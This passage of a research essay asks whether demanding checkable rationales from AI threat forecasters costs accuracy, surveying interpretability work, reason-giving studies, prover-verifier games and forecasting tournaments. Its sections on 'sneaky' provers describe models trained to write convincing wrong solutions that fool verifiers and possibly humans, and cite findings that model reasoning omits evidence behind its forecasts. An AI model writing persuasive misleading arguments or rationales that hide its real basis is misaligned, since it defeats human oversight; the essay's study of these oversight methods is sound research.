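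These findings are compatible. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) uses statistical learning theory to show that requiring interpretability can reduce accuracy, improve it or make no difference. Insisting on a simple model rules out some complicated models that might be better, but when there is little data, it also rules out many that would fit the data by accident and then forecast badly. Records of dam failures are sparse, so a simple model trained on them alone might do as well as a complicated one. An AI that has also learned from millions of radar images and engineering reports could lose much more accuracy if it had to be replaced by a simple model.

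Some methods for building interpretable models would discard the twenty weak signs by design. Rudin describes one that penalizes each condition in the model. At a penalty of 0.01, each additional condition has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Fifteen extra signs would have to reduce it by at least fifteen points, which is impossible when only 1% of dams fail.

Another option is to keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much is missing. They used explanations that describe how each input affects a model's output, and added up the effects to make a new predictor. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it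 ranks a random case in which the event happened above a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Best model that only adds up separate effects | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Even the best additive model leaves a gap in accuracy, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to interactions between inputs that a list of separate effects can't convey. A blocked drain and a full reservoir, for example, might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. SHAP, a popular explanation method, loses little accuracy, but its explanations covered every input, which is more than a reader could check in an afternoon. In another test, explanations that the researchers had deliberately damaged scored better on two established measures that reward simplicity. An institution that grades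 rationales on simplicity alone could also end up favoring worse ones.

### When people have to give reasons

Summarizing reduces accuracy when the rationale leaves out useful information. Writing a rationale might also reduce accuracy by changing how the forecaster thinks. Psychologists have tested this on people, most directly with basketball forecasts.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the US college championship, in 1995 and again in 1996. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for its prediction. The other followed its gut feelings without analysis. Those who gave reasons picked 65.2% of winners, against 70.4% for those who did not. The difference was less than half a game out of eight, but it was statistically significant. Tom Adams describes the experiment in the statistics magazine Significance.

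Halberstadt and Levine suggested that looking for reasons brings specific facts to mind, such as an injured player, and that these distract people from the base rate at which the stronger team wins. They also suggested that deliberate thought disrupts experts' automatic skill. Always picking the betting market's favourite would have been right 78.1% of the time, which supports the first idea. But the researchers told the second group to rely on intuition, so the experiment can't show whether listing reasons hurt the first group or relying on intuition helped the second.

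The finding may not be real. Langbehn (2023), in *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, tried to replicate it for a master's thesis. Across five experiments, relying on gut feeling did not make sports forecasts more accurate or make people more confident in them. Five failures to find the effect outweigh one success, although a small effect could still exist. The basketball result is therefore weak support for the claim that giving reasons impairs judgement.

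A much larger experiment tested the effect of judging forecasters on their reasoning instead of their results. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. About 1,850 people forecast such things as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They all first took the same 90-minute training course, which included looking for base rates. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy alone, on process alone, or on an equal mix of the two.

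Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written justifications were. The other half rewarded habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. For yes-or-no questions, these equal 0.14, 0.15 and 0.165 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The process group fell further behind as the season went on.

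For individual forecasters, the differences were much smaller. The process group did only slightly worse than the accuracy group, and on a second measure of error the difference was not significant. The mixed group did about as well as the accuracy group. The process group's justifications led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group's, but these changes improved readers' forecasts no more than changes prompted by the other groups' justifications.

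The experiment tested what happens when the quality of the justification replaces accuracy as the goal. It didn't test whether writing a justification is harmful, because all three groups could write them. The closest parallel is training an AI on people's ratings of its rationales and never on outcomes. The mixed group's results suggest that continuing to reward accuracy as well can prevent most of the harm.

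Other research on holding people accountable has had mixed results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites earlier studies in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates under some conditions. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of randomness, and sometimes made performance worse. Many threat forecasts are politically charged and concern events with a lot of randomness.

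### When language models have to give reasons

Asking a language model for reasons can also change its answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation.

Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly made the same choices each time, while conversational models often changed theirs. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved the conversational models towards the gamble with the higher average payoff, here the 80% chance of 5,000. Asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. Picking the higher average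 payoff is also a different skill from forecasting. Still, the results show that asking for reasons can change a model's choice, and that longer reasons are not always better.

Two smaller results point the same way. *WordPolo* (2026) tested o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, on a word-guessing game. When the model had to explain each guess before making it, its success rate fell from 62% to 48%. Each condition had 50 games, so the difference was seven games and could be due to chance. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what probability they associate with words such as "unlikely". Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but for "possible" it made the answers of several leading models vary much more, perhaps because explaining the word brought out more than one meaning.

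*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a language model's internal activity during forecasting and found that the forecast was largely fixed before the written reasoning began. The reasoning also left out evidence that had influenced the forecast. Simple tools that read the internal activity recovered better-calibrated probabilities than the ones the model stated.

If an AI works this way, demanding a rationale may not reduce accuracy, because the system forecasts from all its evidence and then writes something to go with the number. But the rationale doesn't support the forecast. The engineers would see a forecast of 66% beside five signs that justify 3.6%. They lose accuracy if they insist that the number follow from the reasons, and otherwise they still have to trust the system. Developers can also train models to give answers that people can check, but this measurably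 reduces accuracy too.

### Scattered evidence and decisive facts

The twenty signs are close to a worst case because the evidence is spread evenly among them. Suppose instead that a sonar survey has found a hole in the foundation, and that such holes are 190 times as common among dams about to fail as among other dams. The forecast is again 66%, but the engineers can confirm it by checking one survey, so the requirement does not reduce accuracy. If instead one sign multiplies the odds by 13.8 and ten others multiply them by 1.3 each, the full forecast is still 66%, but engineers who check only the five strongest signs reach 28%.

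Real threats vary in the same way. A forecast that a new virus will spread widely may depend mostly on a few laboratory and hospital reports showing that it passes easily between people. A forecast of a coup may depend on dozens of small changes in appointments, troop movements and the tone of official newspapers, none of which means much alone.

The loss also falls mainly on warnings. If the risk is 0.2% and the checkable evidence supports only the base rate of 1%, the squared gap is 0.00006. For the dam with all twenty signs, it is 0.39. Harms worth worrying about often have low base rates, so an alarming forecast needs a lot of evidence, while a reassuring one can stay close to the base rate. When the evidence consists of many weak signs, an explanation requirement will tend to lower the alarming forecasts while barely changing the reassuring ones.

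Institutions can estimate how much accuracy they lose. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The dam's operators could do something similar by asking the system for two forecasts for each of several thousand dams, one using all its evidence and one using only what their engineers can check. The average squared difference between the two forecasts estimates the loss, and the operators can calculate it without waiting to see which dams fail. This estimate is right only if the full forecasts are accurate. If the system is overconfident, some of the difference may come from errors in the full forecasts, which the engineers are better off without.

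## Can a model be trained to be both accurate and checkable?

An AI system that forecasts first and writes its reasons afterwards has no incentive to write reasons that people can check. Developers can create that incentive in training by rewarding a model when a weaker reader can tell whether its answer is right. In the best-known method, the prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) gives an answer with reasons, and a weaker model (the verifier) judges whether the answer is correct. A model does the judging because training needs far more judgements than engineers have time to make. Researchers have tried the method mainly on school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer.

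### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game based on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a trustworthy but limited checker can learn from a powerful source it can't trust. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and misleads it when the right answer is no.

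A verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to accept when the right answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can get it to accept when the right answer is no. A useful verifier needs both properties, since one that always accepts is complete and one that always rejects is sound.

In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign if there was one, and otherwise those of the most convincing patch it could find. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected nearly all the false claims, while another verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover accepted all of them.

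The outcome also depends on who commits first. If the prover fixes its strategy and the verifier then adapts, the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can pick a rule that gives the answer to that question and ignores the prover. If both choose at once, they may find a good protocol or get stuck with one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the question, and the prover responds to that rule, every equilibrium is complete and sound. A dam's operators could do the same by publishing what evidence they will accept before they receive a forecast.

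### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to grade-school word problems. The prover, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, had to find the answer as well as defend it. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover.

For each problem, an instruction gave the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. Each round of training went as follows:

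1. A fresh verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles.
3. The new solutions, including sneaky ones that fooled the verifier, go into the mixture for the next round.

A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

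Let *v*, between 0 and 1, be the verifier's score for a solution, and let *c* be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier minimises its average error over both roles,

½ E[*l*(*v*, *c*) | helpful] + ½ E[*l*(*v*, *c*) | sneaky],

where *l* is any measure of error that is zero only when *v* equals *c*. The squared difference would do, which makes this a Brier score. The prover's reward is *r*(*v*, *q*), where *q* is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. Every solution that fits the role must earn more than every solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher *v* must earn more.

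Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first exists exactly when the game is complete and sound. Completeness means the helpful prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts its answer. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would gain by writing it, so this would not be an equilibrium.

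The theorem assumes that every problem has some solutions that are definitely correct and others that are definitely wrong, that a prover could produce any solution to any problem, and that a verifier can reach zero error. Real language models meet the last two conditions only roughly, and nothing guarantees that training finds the equilibrium.

The reward that worked best in practice differs from the one in the theory. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and *u* is how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the batch average.

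| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above average | +*u* | −*u* |
| Wrong, above average | −*u* | +*u* |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts being convincing ahead of fitting the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit its role. Training went worse, apparently because helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style, without learning to check the mathematics.

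### What happened to accuracy and to human readers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began writing long solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and these eventually became largely unintelligible.

In a test for OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made almost 16,000 judgements. They were slower with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and the paper reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions.

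People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged the untrained starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. So the game made the prover more accurate and kept its solutions about as readable as the starting model's, but no more readable.

People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, though it stayed fairly high. The pilot study had only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have grown tired. If the decline is real, training that makes a small verifier harder to fool also produces a model better at fooling people.

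OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky errors changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which a reader could catch with a calculator. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 but does the arithmetic correctly, so a reader has to compare the equation with the story to catch the error. Most errors in a threat forecast would be of this second kind, because the hard part is turning a situation into numbers.

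The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the other model. According to OpenAI, training with the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone did, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40%.

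Kirchner and colleagues warned that their method may overstate the legibility tax. The prover's solution was both its working and its explanation, so making the explanation tidy also restricted how the model could think. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to write up the result.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. A "sneaky" translator, which was told the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

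| System | Problems correct |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator reduced correct answers by about one problem in a thousand, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator started from the solver's full working. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 22.3% and 56.9%.

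They also ran no test with human readers, so their evidence that the translations are easier to check is that they became shorter and more structured. One of their own samples casts doubt on this. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's solution calculates that the library lent 126 books today and then states "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to work out the missing step to tell which answer is right.

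Kim and Lee use "faithful" differently from most research on explanations. They call the translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The translator is also instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. A translator that gave an unrelated argument for the same answer would still count as faithful.

This matters most when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. The translator must then argue for the wrong answer. At the theoretical equilibrium this does no harm, because a sound verifier rejects the argument. Kim and Lee's practical reward is meant to limit the damage by penalising arguments for a wrong answer more heavily the further they score above average. But an argument that scores below average or changes the answer always gets −2. The translator writes four versions at a time,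 and the scores are scaled so that the best can be at most about 1.7 above average. Even the most convincing defence of a mistake is therefore penalised less than a weak defence or a correction.

If the dam system forecasts a 60% risk when the real risk is 6%, a translator trained this way would write a case for 60%. The engineers would depend entirely on the verifier, or on their own ability to check the case, to catch the error.

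### When the verifier is out of its depth

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment showed that training can make checking quicker for people who could have solved most of the problems themselves, given a few minutes. The dam's engineers could spend a whole afternoon checking a rationale, but they would not reach 60% on their own however long they had.

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's compute relative to the prover's. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. The answer to a problem about the age of Shawna's father, for example, was that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it did not become harder to fool from round to round. Nobody knows where an engineer checking a superhuman forecaster would fall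 on this scale, and compute may be the wrong measure, because the engineer's disadvantage is often a lack of knowledge.

Later work suggests that missing knowledge does more harm than missing computing power. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model, the prover, defend its answers to multiple-choice questions. Another, the verifier, challenged the weakest points and then accepted or rejected each answer. Neither model had been trained for this task. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science set, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculated how often the verifier accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones, counting only answers the prover had not changed. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which acceptance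 should multiply the odds that an answer is right.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |

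Haiku's approval was useful evidence that an answer was right on the science questions, but not on the harder exam, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, a difference that could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly assess and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. An engineer might do the same when reading about an unfamiliar kind of radar signal.

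Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar divide between subjects. They collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and measured how much each helped a much weaker model finish the same problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, and the most accurate model came eleventh for helpfulness. In mathematics, weak models were also better at spotting errors in the reasoning of models that scored well for helpfulness. In logic puzzles, the weak models raised fewer false alarms on such reasoning but caught no more errors. In science questions, there was no benefit once the researchers allowed for the length of the reasoning. This is probably because a reader can redo a calculation but can't work out an unfamiliar fact from the page, such as how often a certain crack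 precedes a collapse.

Careful procedure can partly make up for a reader's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many checks a fallible person needs before accepting a claim. In their example, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and a reviewer checks them at random and gets nine checks in ten right. The reviewer needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Each extra check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a good schedule. A rationale with one false reading among a hundred would pose the same problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols that tolerate some wrong human answers, but in one of its two settings the final result must stay the same when a few of those answers change. A forecast does not meet that condition if it drops from 66% to 14% when the engineers change their view of how much minor signs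 matter.

### Forecasts have no answer key

Both training methods use correct answers to label the solutions that the verifier learns from and to determine the rewards for the helpful and sneaky provers. Kim and Lee's version also uses them to train the solver. OpenAI lists the need for such labels as a limitation, and Kirchner and colleagues expected the method to be less relevant where labels are too difficult or expensive to collect.

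Past forecasts have known outcomes, but a single outcome can't show whether a probability was correct. Suppose the verifier reads a rationale and outputs its own probability that a dam will fail. If the real risk is 60% and the verifier outputs exactly that, its expected Brier score is still 0.24. The equilibrium theorem requires an error of zero, so it doesn't apply. Anil and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the question determines the answer, and one of two dams with identical records may fail while the other holds. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to statements that are definitely true or false.

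Developers could adapt the game by rewarding the helpful prover for improving the verifier's Brier score and the sneaky prover for making it worse. This resembles the scheme in which a supervisor pays experts according to how much their reports improve the supervisor's forecast. The incentives would still be sound, because the helpful prover would do best on average by moving the verifier's forecast to the real risk. However, there is no proof that the verifier would become hard to fool.

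Training would be much noisier than in mathematics, though, where a wrong answer to a word problem is wrong every time. If a misleading rationale leads the verifier to put a dam's risk of failure at 1% when it is really 2%, the game still rewards the rationale whenever the dam survives, 98 times in 100. As with a track record, it could take thousands of cases before the penalties reliably outweighed the rewards.

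There are thousands of past cases to train on for exchange rates and minor legislation, but not for dam failures or engineered pandemics. Successful precautions also make it hard to tell whether some threat forecasts were right. Developers would therefore have to train a model on ordinary questions and hope that it still writes checkable reasons when it forecasts threats. Kirchner and colleagues think training on varied subjects might achieve this, but they used a single set of problems and did not test the idea.

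Another option is to use expert forecasters' judgements as the answer key. This would work for forecasts that experts can already make. But when the AI correctly predicts a threat that the experts miss, the key would mark its forecast as wrong, and the verifier would learn to reject the warnings that make a superhuman forecaster worth having.

Kirchner and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, and not for correctness. The prover eventually found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, and they stopped each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the collapse in later rounds, and some verifiers withstood the attack for as long as it ran. But the retraining still required knowing which solutions were correct.

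### Translating a number that the evidence on the page doesn't support

Using a solver and a translator looks well suited to threat forecasts, because the solver could use all the evidence and only the translator's write-up would have to be simple. The approach works in grade-school mathematics because every correct answer has a short proof, so the translator only has to find it.

A correct forecast may have no short proof. For the dam with twenty weak warning signs, the full evidence supports 66%, but the five signs that engineers have time to check support only 3.6%. The translator must end at 66% to match the solver. It can list the five signs and leave the step to 66% unexplained, like the missing addition in the library problem, or it can fill the gap with something that sounds adequate. A sneaky translator could write the same page about a dam that has only the five signs. No verifier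 that sees only the page can accept the correct 66% and reject the false one, so completeness and soundness can't both hold.

Checkability still reduces accuracy in this case, because engineers who act only on what they can confirm are limited to the five signs. Separating the solver from the translator prevents the loss of accuracy that comes from making a model think in simple steps, but not the loss that comes from leaving out evidence.

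The methods are more promising when a few decisive facts support the forecast, such as a hole in the foundation shown by a sonar survey. In such cases there is a short, sound argument for the forecast, and training could teach the system to present it instead of burying it among 212 sources.

Some parts of a rationale, such as its citations and arithmetic, also have definite right answers. Developers could plant errors in these parts, so they would know what the verifier should catch without waiting for a dam to fail. Roytburg and colleagues did this in their tests by having a larger model insert a mistake partway through a piece of reasoning and carry it through to the conclusion. A sneaky prover could likewise change one seepage reading or leave out the replacement of a gauge, and the verifier would learn to look for such changes. The engineers could use a verifier trained this way to check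 that the evidence in a rationale is real, but they would still have to judge whether it justifies a probability of 60%.

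## Can readers tell a good forecast by its explanation?

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence of how well people can judge whether a rationale justifies its forecast, because thousands of forecasters have recorded their reasons and the outcomes are now known.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters could choose to add a rationale to each probability. The researchers used only yes-or-no questions and kept each forecaster's first rationale on a question, excluding rationales under ten words. Many of those short rationales were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. That left 55,463 forecasts with rationales, and half of the rationales were no longer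 than 35 words.

The researchers then described sixty patterns that they expected to be linked to good or bad forecasting. Statistical reasoning, for example, means looking at past cases and perhaps working out a base rate. Simplification bias means oversimplifying a complicated situation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 for each pattern, at a total cost of about $400. The researchers dropped the ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including breaking a forecast into smaller estimates and assessing how reliable a source is. An institution might well demand both of these from an AI, but the study can't show whether they are linked to accuracy.

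A regression combined the remaining fifty patterns into one score for each rationale. Because some questions are harder than others, Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy against other forecasters. They took the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the question, calculated its Brier score, and subtracted the forecaster's own score. A positive result means the forecaster was more accurate than that median.

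The pattern score had a correlation of .19 with this measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for older methods of text analysis, such as counting emotional words, was .06. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-scoring of two rationales would belong to the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time.

That is a weak signal, but chance limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of a single forecast. In a comparison across seasons, the pattern score correlated with single-forecast accuracy at .16, while the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated with it at only .13.

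Averaging over many forecasts by the same person removes much of this noise. For forecasters with rationales on at least ten questions, the correlation between pattern score and accuracy rose to .51. In the comparison across seasons, past accuracy predicted a forecaster's accuracy better than the pattern score did, at .70 against .55. So a track record, where one exists, is more informative than rationales, but rationales still help in judging forecasters who have no record yet.

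A match between the rationale and the probability had the most positive weight of any pattern. For example, a rationale that calls an event very unlikely matches a forecast of 3% but not one of 40%. Extreme confidence counted most against a forecast, followed by confirmation bias, which here means citing evidence for one outcome without looking for evidence of others.

### What human readers reward

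In the tournament's final season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated some of these rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. They were well prepared, because they had already forecast the same questions and had a checklist of good forecasting habits. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated with accuracy at .07, compared with .23 for the pattern score. Under the same bell-curve assumption, choosing the higher-rated of two rationales would pick the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

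The raters seem to have rewarded length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its rating at .62 but with its accuracy at −.03. Rationales full of facts did tend to come with better forecasts, but raters gave facts too much weight. They barely penalised extreme confidence, the strongest predictor of a poor forecast in the regression. They also agreed only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of .33 between the ratings of pairs who had rated many of the same rationales.

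However, the comparison favored GPT-4o over the human raters. GPT-4o saw the forecast probability, but the raters saw only the rationale, so they couldn't check whether the two matched, which was the pattern with the most weight in the score. The researchers had also fitted the pattern score to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness. Engineers who read a rationale next to a 60% forecast could check whether they match, and might do better than the raters.

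A second dataset supports a more favorable view of human readers. It came from a team forecasting experiment with questions that resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended. Readers rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. These ratings correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than the pattern score did. Karvetski and colleagues had fitted that score to the old tournament and did not refit it to the new data.

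| Dataset | What the researchers compared | Human ratings | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA tournament | 5,190 forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| IARPA tournament | 141 forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| Team experiment | 42,809 forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| Team experiment | 2,221 forecasters | .33 | .46 |

Length correlated most strongly with these ratings, at .53. Still, a correlation of .19 shows that people can get some information from a rationale. The question people are asked may matter, since "did this help you update?" is closer to accuracy than "does this follow the checklist?" But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the question explains their different results.

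An institution that used a model instead of human readers to screen rationales could get very different results from a small change in procedure. GPT-4o normally scored all sixty patterns at once. When the researchers asked about one pattern at a time, it reported a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases, which it had not done when it scored the patterns together.

### Weak forecasts are easier to spot

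Karvetski and colleagues also sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. In the lowest group, the average forecast's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's. By the third group, the difference was 0.04. Accuracy then hardly changed, improving by 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

Human ratings in the tournament had the same limitation. The shortfall against the crowd fell from 0.10 in the first group to 0.05 in the third, but the ratings could not separate better from worse forecasts within the middle or top third. Ratings in the team experiment separated forecasts throughout the range, though again most clearly at the bottom.

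This makes sense, because a careless rationale is good evidence that the forecaster was careless, but a forecaster can write a careful one without knowing everything important. An engineer might write an excellent page about seepage through a dam without having heard about the crack on the other side. Institutions could therefore use rationales to reject forecasts but not to approve them.

But this works only if some of the rationales are visibly bad. In the tournament, people wrote that they had a feeling about something, or gave a number that contradicted their own argument. A modern AI system seldom does either. The rationale that FutureSearch's system wrote about halving the rate of colds had four sensible reasons and 212 sources, so it would probably have scored well above the lowest group. If nearly all of an AI's rationales score in the range where the score is a poor guide to accuracy,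 the score won't help much in telling its good forecasts from its bad ones.

The correlations also come from rationales that people wrote before anyone considered rewarding the sixty patterns. Rewarding a system for rationales that win approval would encourage it to produce those patterns, whether or not its forecasts were any better.

A randomised experiment within the tournament suggests that rationales can improve without much change in accuracy. The organisers gave some forecasters probability training that covered base rates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had this training with 199 who didn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales (42.5 words on average, compared with 29.0) and used more statistical reasoning, even allowing for length. Their forecasts were not significantly more accurate, though an experiment of this size could have missed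 a modest improvement.

### What explanations do to decisions

A rating measures what people think of a rationale, whereas an explanation requirement depends on what they do after reading it. Suppose the dam system raises fifty alarms and only one is real. As before, lowering a reservoir costs $40 million and a collapse costs $2 billion. If the engineers act on a real alarm with probability *a* and on each false alarm with probability *b*, the expected net benefit is

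*a* × ($2 billion − $40 million) − 49 × *b* × $40 million = $1.96 billion × (*a* − *b*).

Acting on every alarm and ignoring every alarm both have a net benefit of zero. Explanations help only if they widen the gap between the share of real alarms that engineers believe and the share of false ones. If explanations convince them of 90% of real alarms and 50% of false ones, the benefit is about $780 million. Raising both percentages by the same amount doesn't change the benefit.

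*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations widen this gap. The 320 participants, recruited online, each made 20 predictions. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

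None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions. In terms of the dam, *b* rose at least as much as *a*.

Accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive, contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had expected. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide but did not increase reliance beyond the level for neutral ones, perhaps because readers noticed the exaggerated language. An institution might gain little by banning loaded language from rationales, because the plain explanations raised reliance the most in this experiment.

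Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the effect depends heavily on the task. In their first study, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picking the missing panel. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw the answer and rose when they saw the explanation, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

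In a second study, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. This is only tentative evidence for showing probabilities instead of prose. According to the August 2026 revision of the April paper, the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant for either error correction (p = .055) or accuracy. The explanations and probabilities also came from two different AI models, so even a real difference might not be due to the format.

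The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In these, the test-taker reads a short argument and, for example, picks the statement that would weaken it. Each of the four groups had 20 students. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

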